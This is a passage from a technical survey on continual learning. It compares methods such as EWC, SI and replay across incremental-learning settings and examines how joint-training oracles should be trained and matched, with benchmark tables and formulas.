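The sum covers only the active units, which are the possible answers. Suppose a network that has finished all five tasks processes an image of a 2. Its scores are 3 for the digit 2, 1 for the digit 3, 6 for the digit 8, 5 for the digit 9 and 0 for the rest. With the task label, only the units for 2 and 3 are active, and the correct answer has a probability of 88%. Without the label, all ten units are active, and the same network with the same weights gives the correct answer a probability of 3% and answers 8.

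Context-dependent gating (XdG), an architectural method, uses the task label to switch off a different random set of hidden units for each task. Like progressive networks and PackNet, it needs the label at test time, so rankings in the domain-incremental and class-incremental settings leave it out.

### Two comparisons from 2018 and 2019

Van de Ven and Tolias ran Split MNIST in all three settings. Every method trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for 2,000 updates per task. They searched for the best strength of each weight penalty and averaged 20 runs. The table gives final average accuracy in per cent. Synaptic intelligence (SI) is related to EWC and estimates each weight's importance during training. Deep generative replay trains a second network to produce images of digits from earlier tasks.

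| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| SI | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.57 | 71.50 | 23.85 |
| Deep generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
| Joint-training oracle | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

With task labels, EWC closes 92% of the gap between the naive run and the oracle, compared with 12% in domain-incremental learning and 0.1% in class-incremental learning. In class-incremental learning, a network would score 20% if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and never recognised the other eight. Replay scores about the same as the regularisation methods when task labels are available, but at least 24 points higher when they are not.

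EWC can do well without task labels if the classes stay the same. In domain-incremental learning on ten permuted MNIST tasks, it reached 94.31% accuracy, compared with 78.51% for naive training and 97.59% for the oracle. Learning without Forgetting beat EWC on Split MNIST but scored 72.64% on permuted MNIST, below naive training. Van de Ven and Tolias suspect that Learning without Forgetting fails when the scrambled images of different tasks have nothing in common.

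*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compares the published methods with simple baselines on Split MNIST. One baseline, L2, is EWC without the importance values, so it penalises changes to all weights equally. Another is plain replay, with a buffer that uses as much memory as the stored weights of SI and of a compact version of EWC. The buffer holds 1,100 images at 32 bits per pixel, or 4,400 at 8 bits. Each result is an average of ten runs.

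| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training, Adam optimiser | 93.46 | 55.16 | 19.71 |
| Naive training, plain gradient descent | 97.98 | 63.20 | 19.46 |
| L2 | 98.18 | 66.00 | 22.52 |
| EWC | 97.70 | 58.85 | 19.80 |
| SI | 98.56 | 64.76 | 19.67 |
| Plain replay, 1,100 images | 99.40 | 95.16 | 90.78 |
| Plain replay, 4,400 images | 99.57 | 97.11 | 95.59 |
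| Joint-training oracle | 99.52 | 98.59 | 97.53 |

With task labels, EWC beats the naive run by 4.2 points if the naive run uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but trails it by 0.3 points if the naive run uses plain gradient descent. L2 scored higher than EWC in every setting, although the difference with task labels is within the spread between runs. Plain replay with 4,400 images also beat deep generative replay in all three settings, most clearly in class-incremental learning (95.59% against 91.24%). The generative replay figures come from van de Ven and Tolias, so the two studies are not fully independent.

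### Reruns with harder images and newer code

Van de Ven and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 on Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes each. They trained the network's convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of similar images with different classes, and froze them before the first task. The replay buffer held 100 exemplars per class.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
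|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Separate small networks | 76.83 | Not possible | Not possible |
| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Plain experience replay | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint-training oracle | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

Learning without Forgetting leads plain replay by 2.2 points with task labels and trails it by 12 points in class-incremental learning.

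The method in the second row divides the weights among ten small networks, one per task, so it can't forget anything. It scored higher than EWC and plain replay, so those two methods gained nothing overall from sharing a network between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues consider it a more suitable lower reference for task-incremental learning than the naive run. A method can beat it only if learning one task helps with another.

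EWC still performs poorly in class-incremental learning when run in newer code. Li and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-100 without task labels in LibContinual, a 2025 library of continual-learning methods. Its final accuracy was 10.95% with ten tasks and 20.55% with five, close to the 10% and 20% that a model would get by classifying the last task perfectly and every earlier task wrongly.

*Task-Focused Consolidation with Spaced Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Split MNIST, with 10.28% for naive training, 20.37% for EWC, 32.58% for SI and 90.44% for plain replay. The setting was probably class-incremental, since guessing gives 50% in the other two. EWC scored about twice as high as naive training, but the naive run was unusually weak, at about half its score in the earlier studies. EWC still did no better than a network that recognises only the last pair of digits.

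### Why a weight penalty doesn't separate old classes from new ones

*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for this failure. Suppose the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Neither task requires the network to tell a white cat from a white dog, and a penalty that preserves what it learned on the first task doesn't teach it to do so.

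In their formal version, the network turns an image $x$ into features $\phi(x)$, and each class $i$ has a weight vector $A_i$ in the last layer. The class with the highest product $\langle\phi(x),A_i\rangle$ wins. To classify an image $x$ of an old class $i$ correctly, the network must satisfy the following inequality for every new class $j$:

$$\langle\phi(x),A_i\rangle>\langle\phi(x),A_j\rangle$$

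Training can never check or correct this inequality, because $A_j$ does not exist during the first task and $x$ is no longer available during the second. The penalty protects only the inequalities between classes of the same task.

Lesort and colleagues illustrate this with four points in a plane, one per class, and a single linear layer. The first task contains the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and training gives the weight vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The layer keeps these two vectors fixed, which is the strongest possible protection. The second task contains (0, −2) and (−3, −2), and training gives (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The table shows the score of every class for every point.

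| Point | Correct class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

With a task label, the model chooses only between classes 0 and 1 for the first two points and between classes 2 and 3 for the last two, and it classifies all four correctly. Without the label, it gets all four wrong. A linear layer can classify all four correctly without the label if each class's weight vector has length 1 and the same direction as that class's point. Joint training can find such a solution because it compares all the classes.

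Lesort and colleagues also trained a network on three datasets of ten classes each: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. The regularisation methods clearly beat naive training when task labels were available, but did little better when they weren't. The researchers had chosen the penalty strengths for the test with labels and reused them in the test without labels, which put regularisation at a disadvantage there. But poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because van de Ven and Tolias searched for the best strengths and saw the same failure, as did Hsu and colleagues.

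The argument relies on several assumptions, including that each class appears in only one task. If cats came back during the dog task, the network could compare cats and dogs directly.

Another assumption is that the output units for new classes don't exist during the first task. In the 2022 experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, all output units were active from the start. Training on 0 and 1 therefore lowered the scores of the other eight digits on images of 0 and 1, so the network already scored the correct digits above the later ones when the second task began. A penalty that perfectly preserved the network's behaviour on the old images would preserve that ordering. EWC still reached only 20.64% on Split MNIST, against 19.89% for naive training. Activating only the units of classes seen so far made little difference.

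The argument also assumes that the penalty retains only the decisions within each task. The exact probability distribution over weights, which EWC only approximates, would also record how old images score on the new units. An exact version of EWC could therefore, in principle, solve class-incremental learning.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tested whether a much better approximation of the distribution over weights helps. They sampled a small network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but very accurate method, then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the samples and used it as the starting distribution for the next task. The tasks were simple two-class problems in domain-incremental learning, which is easier than class-incremental learning. Joint training solved all of them, but the sequential version still forgot,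 and a cruder approximation with a separate head for each task did better. The researchers attribute the forgetting to the mixture, which left out regions of weights that the next task needed. They conclude that the separate heads prevented most of the forgetting in the cruder method.

The theoretical result therefore means that weight penalties can't guarantee success, but it doesn't rule out better ones. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) presents a modified EWC that improves class-incremental learning without exemplars. Penalties on outputs also retain more than penalties on weights. For example, Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes in outputs, reaches 25.57% on Split CIFAR-100.

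A pretrained feature extractor solves part of the problem. Lesort and colleagues distinguish two difficulties. The network may never learn features that separate old classes from new ones, and the last layer may fail to use such features even when it has them. Pretraining can supply the features, but the last layer is still never trained on old and new classes together. The EWC score of 8.24% on Split CIFAR-100 came from a network with frozen pretrained layers, although it also had two large trainable layers above them. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) found that regularisation methods with a pretrained encoder still failed in class-incremental learning, even when the features were sufficient.

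Pretrained features help more when the classifier doesn't depend on comparing classes during training. Van de Ven and colleagues also tested a generative classifier, which learns a separate model of each class's features and assigns an image to the class whose model fits best. It compares classes only at test time, so the missing inequality doesn't affect it. It reached 46.83% on Split CIFAR-100, three points below the oracle, without storing any images, but its class models may use up to three times as many weights as the other methods.

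### The same classes in different tasks

Rankings can also change within class-incremental learning. In the LibContinual study, Li and colleagues combined five datasets of ten classes each: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in different typefaces). In the cross-domain version, each task contained the classes of one dataset. In the category-randomised version, they assigned the pooled classes to tasks at random, so a task might contain the digit 7, dogs and airplanes. Both versions end with the same test on all 50 classes.

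The table shows eight of the 20 methods, with final accuracy, its standard deviation across random seeds, and the rank among all 20. RanPAC passes the features of a frozen pretrained network through a fixed random layer and compares the result with a stored prototype of each class. MoE-Adapter4CL adds several small modules, called experts, to a frozen pretrained network and trains a router to choose among them. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA train small additions to a pretrained network's weights. ER-ACE is a replay method that limits sudden changes in the features of old classes.

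| Method | One dataset per task | Rank | Mixed classes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.10 ± 0.07 | 2 | 58.02 ± 4.16 | 11 |
| ER-ACE | 85.85 ± 0.45 | 3 | 82.69 ± 0.53 | 1 |
| InfLoRA | 83.67 ± 0.93 | 6 | 57.13 ± 9.25 | 12 |
| iCaRL | 81.18 ± 0.88 | 8 | 81.79 ± 1.66 | 2 |
| SD-LoRA | 69.03 ± 1.33 | 12 | 73.39 ± 9.60 | 7 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.94 ± 3.14 | 17 | 76.78 ± 6.17 | 6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 39.79 ± 4.55 | 19 | 54.86 ± 5.45 | 14 |
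| EWC | 26.24 ± 4.93 | 20 | 28.70 ± 5.88 | 20 |

RanPAC leads MoE-Adapter4CL by 34 points in the first version and trails it by 19 in the second. A paper that used only the first version would therefore rank these two methods in the opposite order from a paper that used only the second. Replay methods weren't uniformly robust either, since iCaRL gained 0.6 points while LUCIR lost 17.2.

Li and colleagues think RanPAC's fixed random layer can't produce distinct enough features for unrelated classes, while the router in MoE-Adapter4CL can send different kinds of image to different experts. They did not test either explanation by changing the component involved. The gain of Learning without Forgetting fits the earlier result on permuted MNIST. When every task contains images from several datasets, the old network's outputs on new images should carry more information about old classes.

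The variation between seeds makes small differences in the second ranking unreliable. The changes for RanPAC and MoE-Adapter4CL are several times larger than their standard deviations, but SD-LoRA's gain of 4.4 points and EWC's gain of 2.5 are smaller than their standard deviations. The five best methods with mixed classes are also within 2.6 points of each other. If each seed also assigned classes to tasks differently, part of the variation comes from how the classes were grouped.

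Which version is more realistic depends on how data arrives. A company that buys one new image collection at a time resembles the first version. A home robot that has to learn a new plant and a new pair of shoes on the same day, an example from Li and colleagues, resembles the second. A ranking from one grouping applies to that kind of data stream, and claiming that a method is better in general requires results from at least one other grouping of the same classes.

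### The oracle must take the same test

The joint-training oracle and the naive run must receive the same task labels as the compared methods and use the same output heads, with the same units competing during training and testing.

On Split CIFAR-100, the joint-training oracle of van de Ven and colleagues scored 78.78% with task labels and 49.78% in class-incremental learning. The naive run, which has no protection against forgetting, scored 61.43% with task labels, so it would appear to beat the class-incremental oracle by 12 points. Measuring a class-incremental method against the task-label oracle makes the method look worse than it is. Plain replay in class-incremental learning covers 71% of the distance from the class-incremental naive run to the correct oracle, but only 42% of the distance to the task-label oracle.

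Domain-incremental learning also needs its own oracle. Its oracle scored 46.85%, less than the class-incremental oracle, although it chose among ten outputs instead of 100. Each output had to cover ten unrelated classes, one from each task, which is harder to learn than one output per class. Changing which classes share an output can therefore change the oracle's score. The grouping of classes doesn't affect the class-incremental oracle, which trains on all classes at once and has one output for each, so a single oracle could serve both versions of the LibContinual experiment.

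## How to train the joint-training oracle

Even when researchers evaluate the oracle on the same test as the compared methods, its score depends on how they train it. "Joint training" refers to several different training procedures, and their scores can differ by several points on the same data.

### Six reference runs

| Run | Starting weights | Training data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
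| Offline joint training | Random | All tasks at once | How well can this network do if all the data is there from the start? |
| Cumulative retraining | Random, reset at every stage | All tasks so far | How well would the owner do by keeping all data and starting over each time? |
| Incremental joint training | The last checkpoint | All tasks so far | How well can one network do if it learns in stages but never loses data? |
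| Joint fine-tuning | The pretrained checkpoint that the methods also start from | All new tasks at once | What would the pretrained model gain if the new data arrived together? |
| Buffer-only training | Random | Only the exemplars in the buffer | How much can a network learn from the exemplars alone? |
| Separate models | Random for each task | One task per model | Does sharing one network between tasks help or harm? |

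An offline run gives one score for the end of the sequence. Cumulative retraining gives a score for every stage, which researchers need as the reference for intransigence. At the last stage, both runs train on the same data from the same starting point, so their scores should agree apart from random variation. Bhatt, Kumari and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Continual Learning Scenarios and Strategies for Audio Analysis*, ran both on two sequences of six tasks made from recordings of machines. Every run started from a network pretrained on photographs. In the domain-incremental sequence, where the network detects faulty machines under changing conditions, the offline run scored 76.81% and the cumulative run 75.40%. In the class-incremental sequence, where each task adds new types of machine, the offline run scored 90.04% and the cumulative run 88.22%. The tables give one score per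 run and no spread, so the gaps could come from chance or from an undescribed difference in training.

Incremental joint training keeps all the data, but training in repeated phases can still reduce the network's plasticity. Hess and colleagues therefore use it as a fairer target than offline joint training for methods that also update one network in stages. They split each dataset at random into four chunks with the same classes and measured accuracy with a linear probe. On CIFAR-100, incremental training reached 74.29% and offline training reached 75.18%. The difference was much larger for I-JEPA, which learns from unlabelled images by predicting the features of hidden parts. On ImageNet-100, I-JEPA reached 62.64% with incremental training and 69.35% with offline training.

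Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, also use joint training in stages, which they describe as replay with an unlimited buffer. Each batch mixes the tasks in proportion to their length, so if the tasks are equally long, only a tenth of each batch comes from the current task by task ten. They argue that joint training is the right target only if future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. If the environment changes permanently, old data slows learning on the current task. They accept joint training as the standard when remembering old tasks matters in itself.

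Joint fine-tuning uses all the new data, but usually not the data used to pretrain the model. In the ContinualDrive benchmark, Li, Mao and colleagues trained each planner on the shuffled data of all seven scenario groups, starting from the deployed model. PlanTF, one of the two planners, had learned high-speed driving during pretraining, but the joint run contained no training data for high-speed driving. A model can forget during such a run too, and the researchers warn that their joint runs are not upper bounds.

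Bagus and Gepperth trained networks on only the final buffer of each replay method. On MNIST split into five tasks, training on the buffer from the plain replay procedure of Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues gave 35.5% accuracy, while the full procedure reached 86.4%. Naive training reached 19.9% and offline joint training 98.3%. Replay's gain over naive training was therefore much larger than the stored images alone could explain. The buffer-only figure may be too low, though, because that network may have had too few updates. Bagus and Gepperth list one, three and five training passes for their methods but don't say how many this run used. Five passes over 500 images in batches of ten would be only 250 updates, compared with 30,000 for five passes over all of MNIST.

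The published method GDumb deliberately trains a network only on a class-balanced buffer and ignores the rest of the stream. In the class-incremental test of Bhatt and colleagues, GDumb reached 53.15% and replay reached 95.74%, each with 2,000 stored samples.

For an architectural method that can't forget, the natural reference is a separate model per task. The size of these models matters, because a full-size network for every task uses ten times the weights after ten tasks, unlike the ten small networks of van de Ven and colleagues. Lanzillota and colleagues reset the weights at each task boundary and define a measure called transfer efficiency for task $k$:

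$$\text{TE}^k=\text{ALE}^k_{\text{separate}}-\text{ALE}^k_{\text{joint}}$$

Here $\text{ALE}^k$ is the average error during training on task $k$. A positive value means earlier tasks helped. Both runs use the same batch size and number of updates.

### What the oracle must share with the methods

The oracle needs the same network as the continual-learning methods, but the choice of network can favour either the oracle or the methods. In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) searched for the number of layers, layer width and weight decay that worked best for offline training on the whole dataset. They then gave the continual-learning methods about the same number of weights. This favours the oracle, because the best network for joint training may not be the best for learning in stages. When they tuned the size for each method separately,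 scores usually rose, but their conclusions about which method was best did not change.

If the methods train only part of the network, the oracle should train the same part. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) shows that the ranking of continual-learning methods changes with the number of trainable layers. An oracle that updates every layer would benefit from the extra trainable layers as well as from access to all the data. Researchers can train a second oracle on the whole network to measure how much freezing layers reduces performance.

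As well as the same output heads, the oracle must use the same data augmentation as the methods, meaning random changes to the training images such as crops and flips. A run that repeats each image many times is likely to benefit more from augmentation than a run that uses each image twice. The run with more repeats is also likely to benefit more from dropout, which improved the oracle of De Lange and colleagues.

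The optimiser causes a less visible difference. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients, which an offline run builds up once but an incremental joint run must either keep or reset when new data arrives. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) compares the two choices for replay with 1,000 exemplars on Split CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 69.8% when Adam kept its averages and 64.9% when it reset them, with standard deviations of about 3 points. On Split MNIST, average accuracy was about 98% either way, but resetting raised the average minimum accuracy from 48.5% to 81.8%. Resetting can therefore lower the oracle's accuracy on one benchmark and make it more stable on another.

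The learning-rate schedule also differs between sequential and joint training. In ContinualDrive, the sequential runs raised and then lowered the learning rate once for each of the seven groups, while the joint run did so only once. The two kinds of run therefore made their updates at different learning rates, even though the peak rate and the number of updates were nearly the same.

### Matching epochs, updates or convergence

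An epoch is one pass over a training set, so the number of updates in an epoch grows with the size of the set. Some papers set training length in updates for some models and in epochs for others. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) gives two large robot-control models 10,000 updates per task and the smaller baselines 50 epochs per task. With batches of 8 and 16, the large models process 80,000 and 160,000 examples per task. The number of examples the baselines process depends on how much data each task has.

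Suppose ten tasks have 5,000 images each, and naive sequential training makes 20 passes over each task in batches of 100. That is 1,000 updates per task and 10,000 in total. The table shows what happens when a joint run copies this budget in different ways.

| Joint run | Rule | Updates behind the final model | Passes over task 1 | Passes over task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 20 epochs | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
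| Offline | As many updates as one task | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Cumulative retraining | 20 epochs per stage | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Cumulative retraining | 1,000 updates per stage | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Incremental joint | 20 epochs per stage | 55,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Incremental joint | 1,000 updates per stage | 10,000 | 59 | 2 |

An offline run can match the whole naive run on either epochs or updates, because 20 epochs and 10,000 updates are the same amount of training. For runs in stages, the two rules give different amounts. Stage 10 has ten times as much data as stage 1, so 20 epochs per stage make the incremental run 5.5 times as long as the naive one. With equal updates per stage, the total matches, but the network trains on each image of the last task only twice. Cumulative retraining with equal updates per stage is the worst choice, because every reset discards the earlier updates and the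 final model has had only a tenth of the training.

Hess and colleagues gave each of the four CIFAR-100 chunks 9,750 updates with batches of 128, for a total equal to about 100 epochs of offline training. If batches draw evenly on all available images, the incremental joint run passes over the first chunk about 208 times and the last chunk about 25 times. They attribute the gap between their incremental and offline runs to lost plasticity, but this uneven exposure could also contribute.

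Li, Mao and colleagues gave the joint run and the unprotected sequential run the same number of sample visits (times the network processes any example), 8,278,780 each. The joint run needed 32,340 updates and the sequential run 32,420, probably because each of the seven groups ends every epoch with an incomplete batch. Replay made as many updates as the other sequential runs but 19% more sample visits, because it added stored examples to the batches. The oracle therefore made nearly as many updates as replay but processed less data.

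A third rule is to train the oracle until its validation accuracy stops improving. This shows what the network can do with all the data and enough training time. An oracle with a matched budget shows what the same amount of training achieves when the data isn't split into stages. The matched oracle often scores lower, because all tasks together are harder to learn than one task and may need more updates per image, and a lower oracle makes the methods look better than they are. But comparing methods trained on short budgets with a fully converged oracle counts accuracy lost to short training as forgetting. A paper that has enough compute for only one joint run should train to the matched budget, then continue the run to check how much accuracy still improves.

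Bhatt and colleagues searched between 10 and 50 epochs and chose 50 for the domain-incremental sequence. Because 50 was the upper limit of their search, more epochs might have improved the oracle further. Undertraining may also be one reason replay beat both joint runs on their class-incremental sequence.

### The share of the gap closed

The share of the gap closed compares a method's final average accuracy with the two reference runs:

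$$S=\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{method}}-\text{ACC}_{\text{naive}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{ACC}_{\text{naive}}}$$

The fraction of the gap between naive training and the oracle that a method closes is 0 if the method matches naive training and 1 if it matches the oracle, though it can also be negative or exceed 1. Suppose naive training scores 20% and the method scores 70%. With an oracle at 75%, the method closes 50/55 of the gap, or 91%. If longer training raises the oracle to 85%, the same method closes 50/65, or 77%.

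Choosing between two legitimate oracles can matter even more. The table applies the formula to the ImageNet-100 results of Hess and colleagues. Replay stored 12,500 images from each earlier chunk, and all scores are linear-probe accuracies. Barlow Twins is another method that learns from unlabelled images.

| Training | Naive | Replay | Incremental joint | Offline joint | Share, incremental oracle | Share, offline oracle |
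|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 78.27 | 81.27 | 82.75 | 83.68 | 67% | 55% |
| Barlow Twins | 69.25 | 72.59 | 73.50 | 76.42 | 79% | 47% |
| I-JEPA | 53.83 | 60.21 | 62.64 | 69.35 | 72% | 41% |

Replay works best with Barlow Twins and worst with labels when measured against the incremental oracle, but best with labels and worst with I-JEPA when measured against the offline oracle. In these results, replay closes most of the gap to one oracle for all three kinds of training, but to the other oracle for only one of them.

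On a single benchmark with one naive run and one oracle, the share ranks methods in the same order as final accuracy, because the formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides them all by another. The ranking can change when a paper averages shares over several benchmarks. In an invented example, naive training scores 20% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, method A scores 70%, method B 60% and the oracle 80%. On the second, A scores 50%, B 60% and the oracle 70%. The average share is 72% for A and 73% for B. If longer training raises the second oracle to 90%, the averages become 63% for A and 62% for B, so A now leads although neither method's accuracy has changed.

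The share is also sensitive to noise when the gap is narrow. With the 55-point gap in the first example, one extra point for the oracle lowers the method's share only from 91% to 89%. In the domain-incremental test of Bhatt and colleagues, naive training scored 69.18%, only 7.6 points below the offline oracle. EWC closed 36% of that gap, but 44% of the gap to the cumulative oracle, which scored 1.4 points lower than the offline one. GDumb's share against the offline oracle was −102%, because it scored 61.42%, well below naive training. A paper should print the three accuracies next to the share so that readers can see how wide the gap was.

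### Kemker and colleagues' normalised scores

Kemker and colleagues divide by the oracle's accuracy without subtracting the naive score. They call each task a session and the first session the base set. For $T$ sessions the scores are

$$\Omega_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{\alpha_{\text{base},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}},\qquad \Omega_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\alpha_{\text{new},i},\qquad \Omega_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{\alpha_{\text{all},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}}$$

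After session $i$, $\alpha_{\text{base},i}$ is the accuracy on the base set, $\alpha_{\text{new},i}$ the accuracy on the session just learned, and $\alpha_{\text{all},i}$ the accuracy on everything seen so far. The denominator $\alpha_{\text{ideal}}$ is the offline network's accuracy on the base set. $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ measures stability and $\Omega_{\text{new}}$ measures plasticity. On MNIST with scrambled pixels, the replay method GeppNet had an $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ of 0.912 but an $\Omega_{\text{new}}$ of 0.242, so it retained the first session but learned little afterwards.

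These scores average over the stages, so they describe the whole sequence. But $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ divides by the offline network's accuracy on the base classes, which is a mismatch when the number of classes grows. Suppose the offline network scores 80% on the base classes and 60% on all classes. A continual learner that matches it on both would get 60/80, or 0.75, at the last stage, although it has lost nothing compared with the oracle. Using a separate oracle for each stage, such as cumulative retraining, would avoid this.

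Leaving out the naive score makes weak methods look strong. On the scrambled MNIST images, EWC had an $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ of 0.746, but the network without any protection had 0.702. If 1 stands for the oracle, EWC closed only 15% of the gap between the unprotected network and the oracle. Scores can also exceed 1, as when one variant of GeppNet reached an $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ of 1.007 while learning new classes of sound.

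An oracle with low accuracy distorts any ratio measured against it. Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, recalculated their results with $\Omega_{\text{all}}$. The score rose for two simple convolutional networks on photographed house numbers, but the rise was meaningless because the baseline was at chance level, where small random differences were enough to exceed it.

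Game scores in reinforcement learning have no common scale, so Kemker and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the best performance of a model that learns only that game. The oracle is then a separate model for each game, and a score above 1 would mean that learning other games had helped.

### What recent papers state about their oracles

Four papers from 2026 vary widely in how much detail they give about training the oracle. Hess and colleagues report the network, augmentation, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of updates for both of their joint runs. They used the same schedule for joint and separate training to keep the runs comparable, and they acknowledge that other settings might give higher scores. Their oracles therefore show the effect of data access at fixed settings, and a tuned oracle could be further from the methods it is compared with.

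Li, Mao and colleagues report the starting checkpoint, the number of updates and sample visits, and the single schedule they used. They also report that they kept the last checkpoint instead of choosing one on validation data. Lanzillota and colleagues report that their joint and separate runs use the same number of updates and the same batch size, and they leave the storage that joint training needs out of the budget.

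Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CGL*, leave out much more. They train an agent to operate phone apps, one category of apps at a time, by combining imitation of recorded demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct actions. They report two joint runs, one for each kind of training, but not how many epochs or updates the runs had or whether anyone tuned them. They also report no joint run with their combined method, which would be the closest match to their continual training.

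The two oracles lead to different conclusions about the same result. On the larger of Yao and colleagues' two models, naive sequential imitation got 76.90% of steps right and their method got 82.33%. Joint imitation reached 83.48%, so the method closed 83% of the gap between naive and joint imitation. Joint reinforcement learning reached 82.41%, and measured against that oracle the method closed 99% of the gap. The table that compares the method with both oracles labels these figures as trajectory accuracy, the percentage of action sequences with every step correct, but they are step accuracies. On actual trajectory accuracy, naive imitation scored 23.53%, the method 38.03% and joint imitation 41.66%, so the method closed 80% of the gap. Yao and colleagues give no trajectory accuracy for joint reinforcement learning, so readers can't check whether the method nearly matches that oracle on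 complete sequences.

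## What the gap to the oracle contains, and when the oracle is beaten

In August 2026, Hess and colleagues tested how much of the gap between a continual-learning method and the joint-training oracle comes from forgetting. In their four experiments, forgetting accounted for only 28% to 55% of the gap. Papers usually treat the whole gap as a measure of forgetting. The oracle uses the same network and data, so the sequential run seems to lose accuracy only because it can't revisit old tasks. If that were true, a method that kept every old ability and learned every new task fully would match the oracle.

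### Splitting the gap into three parts

Hess and colleagues split each dataset into four random chunks and compared naive sequential training, incremental joint training, offline joint training and an ensemble. The ensemble trains on one chunk at a time, like the naive run, but keeps a frozen copy of the network after each chunk. At test time, every image passes through all four copies, and a linear probe classifies it from their combined features.

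The ensemble can't forget because its saved copies never change, so its lead over the naive run measures forgetting. Incremental joint training has all the old data and also trains on images from different chunks side by side. Hess and colleagues call the benefit of this mixing "co-observation" and measure it as the lead of incremental joint training over the ensemble. They attribute offline joint training's remaining lead over incremental joint training to loss of plasticity in the incremental run.

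Because the chunks are random, the kind of data stays the same across stages. The researchers chose this setting because it is one of the hardest in which to find an effect beyond forgetting. As on CIFAR-100, the four runs on ImageNet-100 had equal training budgets, with 11,070 updates per chunk when training with labels. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for the naive run and the ensemble, then each part of the gap in points.

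| Training | Naive run | Ensemble | Forgetting | Co-observation | Lost plasticity | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.64 | 70.39 | 5.75 | 3.90 | 0.89 | 10.54 |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.27 | 80.55 | 2.28 | 2.20 | 0.93 | 5.41 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.25 | 71.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.92 | 7.17 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.83 | 59.82 | 5.99 | 2.82 | 6.71 | 15.52 |

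This affects how architectural and replay methods compare. An architectural method that freezes old weights resembles the ensemble, which forgot nothing on CIFAR-100 but covered 55% of the distance to the offline oracle. Replay mixes old and new images in each batch, so it can also gain some of the co-observation benefit.

Hess and colleagues explain co-observation by the tendency of networks to learn the simplest feature that solves the current data. A feature that works across two chunks may be unnecessary for either one alone, in which case the network never learns it, and perfect memory of the old weights can't recover it. In their MNIST example, the first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, a combination that neither task had covered. The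 ensemble beat naive training, but both joint runs beat the ensemble.

The ensemble has four times as many features as a single network. Compressing them to the original number barely changed the results with labels, but it lowered the I-JEPA ensemble from 59.82% to 58.83%, which moves one point from forgetting to co-observation. The gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training also persisted with eight and twelve chunks. The saved copies came from a network that was itself forgetting as it trained, which could have weakened the ensemble. However, building the ensemble from networks trained with protection against forgetting improved it slightly at best.

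The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of combining information across chunks from the benefit of repeating each image less often. When the chunks are random, training on them together also makes the training set larger in each phase. On CIFAR-100, the naive network passes over the same 12,500 images about 100 times before moving to the next chunk, while the incremental joint network trains on all 50,000 in its last phase. The plasticity figure also includes any effect of the incremental run's uneven exposure to early and late chunks.

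### How much of the gap replay closes

Hess and colleagues then ran replay on ImageNet-100 with three buffer sizes and the same number of updates. The columns give the number of images stored from each earlier chunk.

| Training | Replay, 1,250 | Replay, 6,250 | Replay, 12,500 | Ensemble | Incremental joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 79.41 | 80.55 | 81.27 | 80.55 | 82.75 |
| Barlow Twins | 69.68 | 71.63 | 72.59 | 71.25 | 73.50 |
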